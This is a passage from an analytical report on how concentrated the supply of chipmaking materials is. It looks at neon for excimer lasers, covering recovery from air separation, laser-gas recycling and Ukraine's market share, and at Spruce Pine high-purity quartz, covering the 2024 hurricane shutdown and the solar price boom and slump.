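NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, reported in 2009 that KrF lasers had printed features from 180 down to 90 nanometres, and that ArF lasers had then taken over down to 32. Chipmakers reached the finer end of the ArF range with immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. To print even finer features, they split one dense pattern over several exposures, which uses more laser pulses and more gas for each layer.

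EUV machines can replace several such exposures with one. On an advanced processor, they typically print the contacts to the transistors and the lowest levels of wiring. ArF and KrF lasers print the wider wiring above and the masks that control where charged atoms enter the silicon. Flash memory, power components and the simpler control chips in cars and robots are printed almost entirely with DUV machines.

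The tin-plasma source in EUV machines needs no neon, and it seems unlikely to be replaced soon. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* that ASML is staying with plasma and working towards 1,000-watt sources. A particle accelerator, the alternative ASML passed over, wouldn't need neon either.

Tom's Hardware suggests that EUV and other new methods could shrink the industry's neon use dramatically, but machine makers do not seem to be planning for that. In 2025 Nikon's *Introducing the NSR-S333F ArF Scanner* advertised a new model that prints over 300 wafers an hour. In November 2026 Canon announced its first dry (water-free) ArF machine in 24 years, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. Fabs keep such machines for many years. Solid-state lasers could eventually produce the same light without any gas, but Tom's Hardware notes that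 recent Chinese versions are still too weak for industrial use.

### Getting neon out of air

Oxygen boils at −183 °C and nitrogen at −196 °C, but neon stays a gas down to −246 °C. When an air separation unit liquefies air, the neon therefore collects at the cold top of the column with the other gases that do not condense. Interfax-Ukraine's *Expert analysis*, an article promoting a maker of such equipment, says the neon gathers in the waste nitrogen. A plant without the extra equipment to draw off this stream loses the neon.

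The purifier then removes nitrogen, hydrogen and helium from the crude neon. It usually removes the hydrogen by reacting it with oxygen and drying out the water that forms. Cooling and adsorbent materials take out the nitrogen. Helium makes up about 5 ppm of air, so it is roughly a fifth of the remaining gas. Further cooling liquefies the neon and leaves the helium as a gas.

Large plants cost less per unit of capacity. Under the two-thirds scale factor, a rule Jones cites, the cost of a plant grows roughly with its capacity to the power of two thirds, so doubling the capacity raises the cost by only about 59%. Ten small plants cost about 2.15 times as much as one plant with the same total capacity. Large plants also produce enough crude neon in one place to justify the equipment for collecting it. The memory maker SK hynix worked with the gas company TEMC and the steelmaker POSCO to get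 Korean neon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Achieves Domestic Production of Essential Semiconductor Material 'Neon Gas'*.

### How many plants would be enough

Take a plant that makes 3,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. Air contains 209,500 ppm of oxygen and 18 ppm of neon by volume. A neon atom weighs 20.2 units and an oxygen molecule 32.0, so the air that passes through in a year contains

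$$3{,}000 \times 365 \times \frac{18}{209{,}500} \times \frac{20.2}{32.0} \approx 59$$

tonnes of neon. Nine such plants would handle air containing about 535 tonnes, almost exactly the 540 tonnes that chipmakers used in 2021. Chipmaking accounts for around 70% of neon use, as Davies, in *Conflict creates semiconductor crisis*, reports, so supplying every user would take about thirteen plants.

The composition of air is well established, and 3,000 tonnes a day is a realistic size for a single unit, since the largest, at Secunda in South Africa, makes about 5,000. The 540 tonnes is one firm's estimate, but the output of the two Ukrainian producers roughly supports it. SPIE gives 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month for Ingas and 10,000 to 15,000 for Cryoin, a combined 250 to 350 tonnes a year, or about 47% to 65% of 540 tonnes. Some of their gas went to other industries, so this fits the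 usual estimate that they supplied about half of the chipmakers' neon.

The unrealistic assumption in this estimate is that the plants recover all of their neon. If they captured half, chipmakers would need eighteen plants. SPIE reports that the gas company Linde invested 250 million dollars in a neon facility in La Porte, Texas, designed to produce 40 million litres a year, or about 34 tonnes. Sixteen such facilities would have met the chipmakers' demand, which is close to the estimate of eighteen plants.

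The world already separates much more air than this. Most steel is made in converters that use roughly 70 kg of oxygen per tonne of steel, or around 100 million tonnes a year. The air from which that oxygen is separated contains about 5,000 tonnes of neon, nearly ten times what chipmakers used in 2021. Many of the air separation plants are probably too small to make collecting neon worthwhile, so less could be recovered in practice. But the first way to get more neon is to add equipment to large existing plants.

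The world could afford to run air separation plants for their neon alone, even if nobody used the oxygen. Air separation takes about 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of oxygen, so nine plants run only for neon would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 170 million dollars. If the plants recovered less of the neon, the electricity cost would rise in proportion. Building sixteen facilities at Linde's price would cost 4 billion dollars, much less than one leading-edge fab.

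Neon supply depends on equipment rather than on how much neon exists. The atmosphere holds about 65 billion tonnes, and the neon that fabs vent returns to it. But equipment can be scarce for years. Tom's Hardware reports that new air separation units on the US Gulf Coast will not add much neon until near the end of the decade. These plants exist mainly to sell oxygen, and produce more than 18,000 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of neon. A higher neon price therefore gives owners a reason to add collection equipment, but rarely a reason to build a plant.

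### Using less gas in each laser

The cheapest way to save neon is to feed the laser less gas. In 2011 Gigaphoton introduced a control method that used a new way of calibrating the laser's wavelength to end routine replacement of the chamber gas. Gigaphoton (2014) announced a function that cut neon use by about half on its ArF immersion lasers. *Green solution* (Kumazaki, Ohta and colleagues, 2015) describes how the function's software adjusts the gas flow to suit the state of the laser. For the next year's version, Gigaphoton reported a smaller saving of 25% on KrF and dry ArF lasers.

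According to SPIE, laser makers had cut neon consumption by 25% to 70% by 2023 through software and better procedures. The range is wide because it covers different lasers and starting points. A fab can make most of these savings only once. If it had installed the software before a crisis, its normal neon use already reflected the saving, and the software could not stretch its stock any further.

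Lengthening the intervals between gas changes any further would save little neon. Kanken Techno's figures imply that these changes account for less than 10% of gas use, so even eliminating them would save less than that. Most of the remaining neon enters through injections, which the laser needs to keep its gas mixture stable. To save much more, fabs have to clean and reuse the gas that leaves the laser.

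### Recycling the gas

Used laser gas is about 96% neon, more than 50,000 times the concentration in air. The hard part of recycling it is removing the last traces of contamination without disturbing a sensitive mixture. Kanken Techno's machine takes out water and oxygen and breaks down the carbon tetrafluoride. A built-in mass spectrometer, which identifies gases by the mass of their molecules, checks the result. The machine then adds xenon, because repeated recycling depletes it.

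Kanken Techno presented this system in Taiwan in September 2026 with a claimed recycling rate of over 90%. One machine was running on three ArF lasers in a working fab, and the company says it can serve five or more. The company claims to recycle effectively all the gas from injections, which make up over 90% of use, but much less of the gas from refills, so a fab that refilled its lasers more often would get a lower rate from the same machine.

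Gigaphoton's new system for ArF lasers, also from autumn 2026, has a much lower recycling rate, which the company gives as "up to 50%". Tom's Hardware reports that Gigaphoton hopes to raise it by changing the configuration. The company did far better in tests around 2017, when it recycled 85% of the gas from five KrF lasers in a field test and 92% from a single ArF laser in its own facility. It had even announced that recycling could bring neon use as close as possible to zero. The reason for the lower rate is unclear, though Gigaphoton may be cautious about what it promises for every customer's lasers. The drop from 92% in a test on one laser to "up to 50%" in a product nine years later is a good reason to discount other test results.

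SK hynix and TEMC instead capture neon from the fab's exhaust, collect it in a tank and purify it with TEMC's process for reuse. In April 2024 SK hynix announced a recovery rate of 72.7% and a target of 77%. The company calculates this rate by multiplying the emissions, the share captured and the purification yield, so three steps at 90% each would give only 73%.

The table separates what these companies have measured from what they have promised. All the rates come from the companies themselves.

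| System | Share of neon recycled | Basis for the figure | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaphoton, KrF | 85% | Field test on five lasers, about 2017 | Later on sale |
| Gigaphoton, ArF prototype | 92% | In-house test on one laser, about 2017 | Test only |
| EFC, for Cymer lasers | None given at launch | – | Approved by Cymer, 2023 |
| SK hynix and TEMC | 72.7% | Product of three steps | In development, 2024 |
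| Samsung | 75% of lithography needs | Target for 2025 | Plan, 2024 |
| Gigaphoton, ArF product | Up to 50% | Maker's figure | Launched 2026 |
| Kanken Techno, ArF | Over 90% | Three lasers in a working fab | Awaiting approval, 2026 |

Tom's Hardware writes that Samsung and SK hynix began using recycled neon in 2024, but the companies' own plans were more tentative. SK hynix develops recycling methods in five stages and aimed to bring neon and nine other materials to the third, "material evaluation", by 2025. KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* describes Samsung's 75% as a plan for the following year. Neither company appears to have published a rate for a full production line since. Samsung's comparable system for helium covered one production line as of 2025, according to the company's *Using Recycled Materials*.

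Kanken Techno's claim that its system is the first on-site neon recycler for these lasers to reach mass production is doubtful. Jones wrote in 2022 that companies already used recycling systems commercially, and EFC Gases & Advanced Materials' *EFC Launches Cymer-Qualified Neon Gas Recycling System* (2023) announced a product with a laser maker's approval. Kanken Techno was still waiting for approval from both laser makers in September 2026. Its result on three lasers is the best evidence for a high rate on ArF lasers in production, but the sample is very small and the fab is unnamed.

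### What recycling could save in practice

Savings from software and recycling multiply. If software cuts a laser's gas use by a share *a*, and a recycler then returns a share *r* of what remains, the laser needs

$$(1 - a)(1 - r)$$

of its original supply of fresh neon. With both at 50%, it needs a quarter. With 50% from software and 90% from recycling, it needs a twentieth.

The industry's total neon savings depend as much on how many lasers have recyclers as on the recycling rate. Saving 28% of normal use would have carried fabs through nine months without Ukrainian neon. That would take recyclers with a 50% rate serving lasers that use 56% of the industry's neon, or recyclers with a 90% rate serving lasers that use 31%. Making up for the whole lost half of supply would take 50% recyclers serving every laser, or 90% recyclers serving lasers that use about 56% of the neon. If one recycler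 serves five lasers, equipping all 3,400 lasers would take about 700 recyclers.

Fabs could hardly install that many recyclers during a sudden crisis. The laser makers have to approve each design, and a fab will want to check that recycled gas does not spoil its wafers. Gigaphoton's experience with fresh gas suggests that some of this delay is avoidable. In 2015 it introduced a programme to cut the testing of a new gas supplier from 6–12 months to as little as one. Adding a recycler is a bigger change than switching suppliers, however, because the laser then depends on a machine that can break down.

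Fabs also have little financial reason to install recyclers when neon is cheap. SK hynix expected recycling to save 30 million dollars a year at one future fab, but it based this on the 2022 price of neon, which the war had made extremely expensive. KED Global reports that all of South Korea imported only 16.8 million dollars' worth of neon in 2023. The article gives the quantity as 102,782 litres, but by the estimate above that would not run even one laser for a year. The unit is almost certainly kilograms, which would make the average price about 163 dollars per kilogram.

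At that price, the 470,000 litres that one Gigaphoton unit can save in a year are worth about $64,000. At ten times the price, they would be worth about $640,000. A fab that buys a recycler when supply is stable and prices are low is mostly insuring itself against a future shortage or price spike.

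## What production and trade data show about concentration

Published estimates of Spruce Pine's share of the world's high-purity quartz range from 70% to 95%, and estimates of Ukraine's pre-war share of the world's neon range from 45% to 70%. No public body keeps complete figures on either material. Most of the estimates come from a few market research firms, and some changed meaning as other sources repeated them.

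### Spruce Pine's share of the quartz

*Hurricane disrupts key quartz mines in the U.S*, a note from the supply-chain risk firm Everstream, attributes 70% to 90% of "commercial" high-purity quartz to Spruce Pine but does not say who made the estimate. The American Ceramic Society gives the same range, but only for quartz used in crucibles. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* puts the town's share of all high-purity quartz at over 80%. Techcet's estimate in Semiconductor Digest is 95% of "ultra-high purity" quartz, a term it does not define there.

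Chen, Thomas and Johnson of the consultancy CRU estimate in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* that the two Spruce Pine companies and Jiangsu Pacific Quartz together made around 85% of all shipments in 2023. Spruce Pine's share must be lower than that, and Hunterbrook's figure would leave Pacific Quartz with less than 5%. But they write that only the two Spruce Pine companies can make the best grades economically at scale. Spruce Pine could therefore have, for example, 75% of all high-purity quartz and 95% of the grade that chip crucibles need. The share of crucible-grade quartz matters more for chips, but nobody has published the tonnages needed to calculate it.

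The available tonnage figures differ widely. Everstream puts Spruce Pine's combined output at around 20,000 tonnes a year. Robert Goodin of the US Geological Survey estimates US sales at 200,000 tonnes in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025, all from the same two companies (Goodin 2026, in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*).

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Goodin counts quartz with up to 100 ppm of impurities, while CRU's limit is 50 ppm and crucibles need about 15 ppm. Goodin's 2025 price range of 500 to 12,000 dollars a tonne also suggests that the category is very mixed. Even so, Everstream's figure of 20,000 tonnes looks too low for all high-purity quartz, since it is less than a third of the 65,000 tonnes that Chen and colleagues estimate for solar demand alone in 2023. The figure may be old or cover only the best grades.

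Goodin rounds to the nearest 100,000 tonnes to protect the companies' data, so the 2024 figure could represent 150,000 to 250,000 tonnes and the 2025 figure 50,000 to 150,000. The apparent halving could be a fall of four-fifths or almost no fall. There was probably some decline, since USGS (2026) lists high-purity quartz among the industrial minerals whose production value fell most in 2025. Even if the tonnage were exactly 100,000, the value of US output could be anywhere from 50 million to 1.2 billion dollars because the price range is so wide.

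Trade data are no better, because US customs codes mix high-purity quartz with ordinary sand and quartz. Goodin considers a reliable estimate of imports or exports impossible. At least one of the companies sends its quartz abroad for further processing, so a crucible maker's import records may not show where the quartz was mined. Goodin lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other producers but gives no figure for world production. Any figure for Spruce Pine's share of world production therefore depends on a private estimate of the total.

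### Ukraine's share of the neon

In February 2022 the market research firm TrendForce, citing its own research, put Ukraine's share of the world's neon gas at about 70% (*Impending war between Russia and Ukraine may squeeze supply of certain semiconductors*, 2022). Two other articles each applied this figure to a different quantity. Compound Semiconductor's *Ukraine War Could Disrupt Material Supplies* reported it as a share of semiconductor-grade neon, and Assembly's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict Could Affect Semiconductor Gas Supply Long-Term* reported it as a share of neon capacity.

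The figure may also have been out of date. DeCarlo and Goodman report that Ukraine supplied about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014 but only half of the world's neon in 2022, after some chipmakers had found other suppliers. Some estimates for 2014 are as high as 90%.

The range of 45% to 54% comes from Alper's Reuters report, which TechCentral republished. It covers only semiconductor-grade neon from Ingas and Cryoin, and is the only estimate with enough published detail to check. Ingas said about 75% of its neon went to the chip industry. If all of Cryoin's did too, the two firms' stated output would have supplied chipmakers with 214 to 302 tonnes a year, or 40% to 56% of the estimated 540 tonnes chipmakers used.

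Two other sets of figures fit less well with the 300,000 to 420,000 cubic metres of neon that the two firms said they made. DeCarlo and Goodman chart Ukraine's official exports of rare gases on a scale that ends at 50 million dollars. At the 2021 average of 228 dollars per cubic metre, that is at most about 220,000 cubic metres of all these gases together. The EU Joint Research Centre's briefing on the war, *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), cites a German government estimate that the whole world produced only about 360,000 cubic metres of pure neon in 2017.

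| Measure of Ukrainian supply | Measure of the total | Ukraine's share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' figures, sales to chipmakers: 214–302 tonnes | Chipmakers' use in 2021: 540 tonnes | 40–56% |
| Customs data, all rare gases: at most 184 tonnes if all neon | Chipmakers' use in 2021: 540 tonnes | At most 34% |
| Firms' figures, all neon: 252–353 tonnes | World output in 2017: 302 tonnes | 83–117% |

A share above 100% is impossible, so at least one of these inputs is wrong or world output grew a lot after 2017. The firms may also have quoted their capacity rather than their sales, although Cryoin's orders for March 2022, at 13,000 cubic metres, fall within its stated output of 10,000 to 15,000 a month. About half is still the best single guess for early 2022, but a third would not be surprising.

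Confusing crude with purified neon can also double or halve a share. The JRC describes a new South Korean plant with a capacity of 22,000 cubic metres as about 3% of world production in 2017. The 3% comes from dividing by 720,000 cubic metres of crude neon, which is only about half neon. If the plant's capacity is for purified gas, its share would be about 6%.

### How much the United States and South Korea bought

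The claim about US dependence also comes from Techcet. Alper and Freifeld (2022), in *White House tells chip industry to brace for Russian supply disruptions*, cite its estimate that over 90% of US semiconductor-grade neon came from Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* repeats 90% as fact. DeCarlo and Goodman write that Ukraine supplied nearly all the semiconductor-grade neon the US *imported*, which excludes any made in American plants.

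Linde's own account points to a lower share. DeCarlo and Goodman note that Linde and Praxair, which merged in 2018, together made about 70% of US excimer gas. In 2022 Linde's chief executive said that the company got less than 20% of its neon from Ukraine and Russia, as Izabella Kaminska reported in the Taipei Times (2022). Suppose both figures held for the US market, and every other supplier bought only from those two countries. Their share would still have been at most

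$$0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 44\%$$

This is a good reason not to read 90% as a share of all the neon in American fabs. It does not refute Techcet, because Linde's figure covers the whole company and its American business may have relied more on Ukraine. The merged company may also have kept less than 70% of the market.

South Korea is the only major importer whose trade statistics separate neon from other rare gases. Before the war, Ukraine supplied 23% of South Korea's neon imports and Russia 5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*. China was the largest supplier. The Ukrainian and Russian shares are well below the world estimates but compatible with them. The JRC's figures imply that South Korea used about 137,500 cubic metres a year, roughly a fifth of what chipmakers used worldwide. Ukraine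 could still have held half of the world market if it supplied about 57% of the neon used elsewhere.

### Neon shares in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for Ukraine's share of the neon market since the invasion, and the old one still circulates. In February 2025, Opportimes' *World demand for neon* quoted the World Trade Organization as saying that Ukraine meets about half of world demand. But Tom's Hardware, in October 2026, applied "up to 50%" only to the years before 2022, and even Interfax-Ukraine's article promoting Cryoin's equipment uses the past tense when it says Ukraine controlled half the market.

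China is very probably the largest neon producer now. The South China Morning Post published a forecast in 2022 that China's share of world supply would rise to 50%. The JRC, using data from 2018, had already placed 52% of the world's neon refineries there. However, the number of plants is a poor guide to output: Ukraine had three purifiers out of fewer than 20 refineries worldwide, yet may have made half the world's neon.

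Import values can also be misleading. South Korea's imports of rare gases from China rose by $426 million in 2022, to $447 million, according to OEC, a trade-data site. That category includes helium, and the price of neon had risen sharply, so the increase is a poor measure of how much more neon China shipped.

The other new sources are harder to measure. SFA Oxford's *Neon* reports that Taiwan aimed to cover all its own needs by 2025. Air Liquide has added neon production in Japan with government support. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO has built a plant at Gwangyang that can make 130,000 cubic metres of neon, krypton and xenon a year. ChemXplore's *POSCO Air Solution completes high‑purity rare gas plant at Gwangyang* puts that capacity at about 52% of the Korean chip industry's demand for rare gases. The figure combines all three gases and reflects capacity rather than output, so the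 plant's share of Korean neon could be quite different.

### Why few firms enter

DeCarlo and Goodman identify two barriers to making neon for chips. Few sites yield enough crude neon to be worth purifying, and the market is tiny. The US market for excimer gas is worth about $40 million a year, while Linde's neon facility in Texas cost $250 million, more than six times that market's annual revenue. A newcomer that won a quarter of the market would take in $10 million a year, before paying for crude gas, power and staff. It could also export, but each customer would spend months testing the gas before buying.

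High prices during a shortage give investors less reason to add capacity than they might seem to. The JRC cites an estimate that adding capacity takes one to three years, and notes that earlier rare gas shortages lasted no more than two. An investor who starts building when prices jump may therefore finish after they have fallen. Kaminska adds that a handful of big gas companies prefer confidential long-term contracts, which leaves newcomers with no reliable market price and few uncommitted buyers.

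The small size of the market also makes neon cheap to secure for anyone with a reason other than profit. A fab will pay almost any price for neon to keep its machines running, and a government can subsidise a neon plant for a small fraction of what it spends on chip factories. This helps explain why the new supply in Japan has state support and why a steelmaker with its own oxygen plants built the neon plant in Gwangyang.

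Everstream reports that a single Chinese customer agreed in February 2024 to buy $350 million of quartz from Sibelco, so there is money to attract rivals. Chen and colleagues find that many firms are expanding or planning to, especially in processing, but doubt that this will add much top-grade supply, mainly because comparable ore is scarce.

### Sites, owners and sources

Production can be vulnerable because it is in one place, has few owners, or depends on a common source further up the supply chain. Market shares by country or company hide these separate weaknesses.

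The main weakness in Spruce Pine is that the quartz sites are all in one area. Sibelco lists four there, called Crystal, Quartz, Red Hill and Schoolhouse, and The Quartz Corp has its own. A fire at one site would leave the others running, but one storm can cut off all of them. Both companies rely mainly on trucks, and they share the local roads, a CSX freight line and the power supply.

Ownership is also concentrated, though less than location. Sibelco is Belgian and The Quartz Corp has its headquarters in Norway, so a bankruptcy or labour dispute at one would not necessarily stop production at the other. But the US government could restrict exports from both, regardless of who owns them.

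Ingas and Cryoin had different owners and stood about 500 km apart, in Mariupol and Odessa, so no ordinary accident could have closed both. But both were vulnerable to disruptions in the supply of crude neon. Ingas purified Russian crude neon, but two steelworks in Mariupol also produced crude gas, and Interfax-Ukraine names others in Kamianske and Zaporizhzhia, so Alper's description of Ukrainian neon as a by-product of Russian steelmaking is too simple. Even with these local sources, Cryoin's Larissa Bondarenko was unsure in March 2022 whether the company could get more raw material. Russian producers also depended on the Ukrainian purifiers. With those plants shut, the producers reportedly released crude neon into the air because they had nowhere to store it.

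South Korea's new plant may have a similar weakness. POSCO owns 75.1% of the venture that runs it and China's Zhongtai Cryogenic Technology owns the rest, according to The Korea Times' *POSCO ramps up push into industrial gas sector*. In September 2025, Zhongtai was about to start supplying the venture with raw rare gases worth up to $7 million that year, according to *China's Zhongtai to Supply USD7 Million in Rare Gases* (Tang, 2025). Gas purified in Gwangyang counts as Korean, but a Chinese export ban could still cut off part of its raw material. In a press release on ABNewswire (2026), Cryoin announced its own joint venture in South Korea, which would move some production away from the war without adding an independent owner.

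### Stocks, spare capacity and speed

Even an accurate supply share is not enough to work out how long a fab could keep running, because that also depends on its stocks. The JRC found media estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks ranging from 1 to 12 months. If half of supply disappears and users do not cut consumption, a one-month stock lasts two months and a twelve-month stock lasts two years. Users with the smaller stock would run out long before a new plant could open, while those with the larger one might not run out at all.

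Market shares also leave out producers that could start but haven't. The JRC calculated that 40% of the EU steel capacity served by large oxygen plants had no link to rare gas production. The oxygen plants serving that capacity have no share of the neon market, even if their owners could add the equipment quickly. At Spruce Pine, both companies kept expanding in 2025 while US sales fell, so they probably have spare capacity. That capacity would help if demand surged, but not if a flood closed the roads.

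Concentration can encourage buyers to protect themselves. Chen and colleagues note that stocks of high-purity quartz, which has few sellers, are relatively high. Customers of a supplier with 95% of the market may therefore be better prepared for a stoppage than customers of one with 50%, if the larger share led them to stockpile more.

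## What happened to quartz in the 2024 hurricane and the solar boom and slump

Both quartz companies at Spruce Pine stopped work on 26 September 2024, the day before Hurricane Helene flooded the town, halting nearly all the world's supply of crucible-grade quartz for two weeks. By early 2024, a surge in demand from solar manufacturers had driven the price of the best sand in China above 400,000 yuan a tonne, or about $58,000. The price then fell by more than 80% within the year. The storm therefore hit a market that already had too much quartz, which makes its effects easy to misread.

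### The stop and the restart

On 1 October neither company had an expected reopening date, according to the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024). The Quartz Corp called restarting a "second order of priority" after the safety of its staff and their families. Neither quarry was producing when Hunterbrook's reporters walked through the site on 2 October.

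The plants had come through fairly well. Sibelco reported only minor damage and no harm to its finished stock (Mining Weekly, *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*). The Quartz Corp found damage mostly in ancillary units. The bigger obstacles were outside the plants. *North Carolina quartz mines report minor damage from floods* (Doyle, 2024) describes washed-out roads and widespread power and water outages, and Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* adds a closed railway and a lack of mobile phone service. Sibelco said that restoring power was crucial.

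On 10 October Sibelco announced that it had restarted production and shipments and was working back up to full capacity. Accounts of a two-week stop usually rely on this date, which applies only to Sibelco. The Quartz Corp took much longer to restart, and the date has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

Mining companies in North Carolina report to the state each year on the water their plants draw from local streams. Separating quartz from feldspar and mica takes a lot of water, so these reports roughly show when a plant was running. The Quartz Corp's *2024 Annual Water Use Report* for its plant on Grassy Creek shows no water use in October, which the company attributes to hurricane damage, and 17 days of use in November. At its second plant, on the North Toe River, the company also recorded no use in October, then 20 days in November, which means the plant was drawing water again by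 November 11. The stop therefore lasted between five and seven weeks, at least for the steps that need water.

In an undated statement, The Quartz Corp announced a gradual restart and said normal operation was "a matter of weeks" away. The statement may refer to earlier, dry stages of the work. Up to a quarter of the company's workforce was helping the local community at the time, which must have slowed the restart.

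Sibelco North America's *2024 Annual Water Use Report* for its Schoolhouse plant matches the company's announcement. The plant used water on 22 days in October, the number of days from the 10th to the 31st. The company lost five days of data to the storm at its Crystal plant, but the plant also used less water that month.

The table gives average monthly water use in millions of gallons, calculated from the daily rates and days of use in these reports and the reports for 2025.

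| Plant | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Nov–Dec 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibelco, Schoolhouse | 41.0 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Sibelco, Crystal | 14.0 | 13.8 | 8.9 (five days missing) | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| The Quartz Corp, Grassy Creek | 72.6 | 45.4 | 0 | 35.7 | 47.8 |
| The Quartz Corp, North Toe | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0 | 10.4 | – |

Water use is only a rough guide to output, since a plant can recycle more water or pause for maintenance. But The Quartz Corp's two plants had cut their water use by almost half in the three months before October, and the storm affected only a few days of that period. The most likely reason is the solar slump. A company already producing below capacity has less reason to restart quickly after a storm.

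### Why no shortage followed

The calmer forecasts turned out to be right. Hutcheson (2024), in *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat*, expected no material effect on that year's chip market, because earlier disasters had not reduced annual sales and the industry had had plenty of time to plan for this one. Worldwide chip sales rose about 19% in 2024. Much of that growth came from expensive AI chips, so a small loss of wafers would not show up in the total, but no chipmaker seems to have cut output for lack of quartz.

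Hunterbrook had warned that a shortage could raise prices across most of the technology sector if it outlasted stockpiles. The stockpiles lasted, so the warning was never tested. Readers also had reason to treat it with caution, because Hunterbrook disclosed that its affiliated fund held shares in Ferroglobe and Nordic Mining, two other mineral companies. Ed Conway's claim that replacing Spruce Pine's quartz would take months or years also went untested, since nobody had to replace it.

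The Quartz Corp said on 2 October that it expected no critical situation for its customers, because it had built up strong stocks of raw material after the Covid pandemic in Norway, where it refines its quartz. It also held finished sand, and its customers had their own stocks. The Norwegian plant does not give buyers an independent supplier, but it provided a useful reserve outside North America.

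None of these statements includes an estimate of how many months the stocks would have lasted. The best clue comes from the behavior of Chinese crucible makers that spring. *2024 Annual Price Review of PV High-Purity Quartz Sand*, published by the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM, 2025), reports that they held off buying sand for several months as prices fell, and that after more than three months they had only a slight shortage of raw material. This suggests that they had started with much more sand than they immediately needed, though not necessarily three full months of stock, because some deliveries under long-term contracts may have continued and the crucible makers were cutting output.

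By autumn the solar crucible makers had used up much of that sand, but they had built up stocks of finished crucibles, and the quartz producers had built up stocks of unsold sand. Makers of crucibles for chip wafers do not appear to have published their stocks, so their position could have been better or worse.

Prices showed no sign of alarm after the hurricane. A few weeks later, in late 2024, the foreign suppliers of quartz sand to China opened new price talks and cut their prices. The main ones are Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, which had just lost production to the storm. SMM's review of the year explains the price movements quarter by quarter without mentioning the hurricane.

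### How long the stop would have had to last

The supply actually lost was small. Suppose Sibelco normally provides two thirds of Spruce Pine's output, which is a guess, and Spruce Pine provides 90% of crucible-grade quartz. Sibelco was out for about half a month and The Quartz Corp for about 1.4 months, so the loss comes to

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.4\right) \approx 0.7$$

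months of normal world use, or about three weeks. If the two companies were the same size, it would be nearly four weeks. Anyone with a month's stock could have sat it out without saving a gram.

For a longer stop, the formula *T* = *C* / (*s* − *m*) gives the time until users run short. With both companies shut, *s* is 0.9. If users neither cut their use of quartz nor find any elsewhere, a three-month stock lasts 3.3 months and a six-month stock lasts 6.7 months.

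The slump would have lengthened these times. SMM's *New Orders Renegotiated* reports that by late 2024 Chinese solar wafer makers planned to make less than 50 gigawatts of wafers a month, down from over 70 at the start of the year. If overall quartz use was 30% below normal, roughly matching the fall in solar wafers, *m* is 0.3. Three months of normal stock then lasts five months, and six months of stock lasts ten. An outage that autumn would probably have had to last into the spring of 2025 to do serious damage.

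One company stopped for two weeks and the other for six, which is too short to infer what a year-long stop would do. To get through a year with both shut, users would have needed 10.8 months of stock, or 7.2 months with demand as weak as it was in 2024, and it seems unlikely that all of them had that much. The storm also left the ore, the machinery and the staff's knowledge of the process intact. Recovering from the loss of any of these could take far longer than repairing a power line.

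The shutdown also came at a lucky time. A year earlier, solar companies were hoarding sand and paying record prices for it, so a two-week shutdown could have set off a scramble for supplies even if stocks were large enough to cover it.

### The solar boom

Sibelco forecast that its quartz output in 2023 would be over 70% higher than in 2019, a rise of about 14% a year. This was not enough for the solar industry, and in April 2023 Sibelco (2023) announced its $200 million expansion, due to be completed in 2025.

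Sibelco's solar customers then signed further long-term contracts, for more quartz than the first expansion could supply, and paid part of the money in advance. The company began studying the larger second expansion, at a preliminary estimate of $500 million. It had enough ore to expand, since it expected its deposits to last more than 100 years.

A supplier can respond this way to a surge in demand when buyers are willing to share the risk. If they prepay, the supplier doesn't have to worry about losing them before the new plant opens. Buyers still had to manage without the added capacity for about two years, until the first expansion was due to open.

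Makers of solar crucibles managed partly by reserving the best sand for the inner layer. They buy three grades, for the inner, middle and outer layers. At the end of April 2024, SMM's *Weak demand further increased inventory pressure* (2024) put average Chinese prices at 200,000 yuan a tonne for inner-layer sand, 115,000 for the middle layer and 52,000 for the outer. If each layer took a third of the sand, the sand for a layered crucible would cost about 122,000 yuan a tonne, 39% less than inner-layer sand alone.

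They also paid the high prices. A 36-inch solar crucible cost about 22,000 yuan in the spring of 2024, when prices were already past their peak. If a crucible yields three tonnes of silicon before it wears out, and each kilogram makes 50 wafers, it adds about 0.15 yuan to the cost of each wafer. That is a sixth of even the depressed price of solar wafers in May 2026, which is a significant cost in a business with thin margins but not enough to stop production. China's solar wafer makers produced about 73 gigawatts of wafers in March 2024, while quartz sand was still close to its record price. Quartz was expensive during the boom, but it is hard to find evidence that it was the binding constraint on solar output.

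Panic stockpiling by solar module makers also caused part of the shortage, and SMM considers it the main cause of the high prices in early 2024. Stockpiling raises orders before the quartz is needed and lowers them later, when buyers use up their stocks, so orders during the boom exaggerated how much quartz the solar industry was using. The stockpiling also added to the inventories that kept the hurricane from causing a shortage.

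### The slump

The price of inner-layer sand fell from 415,000 yuan a tonne in January 2024 to 75,000 in August, six weeks before the hurricane, according to SMM's *Supply and demand mismatch leads to continuous price decline* (2024). Crucible prices then fell too. On 19 September, a week before the mines stopped, SMM reported that the average price of a 36-inch crucible had dropped by nearly 3,000 yuan within days.

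The table lists SMM's prices, using the midpoint where SMM gave a range. Sand prices are in yuan per tonne for the grade used in the inner layer. Imported sand means sand from Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, at least in the 2024 and 2025 listings.

| Date | Chinese sand | Imported sand | 36-inch solar crucible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
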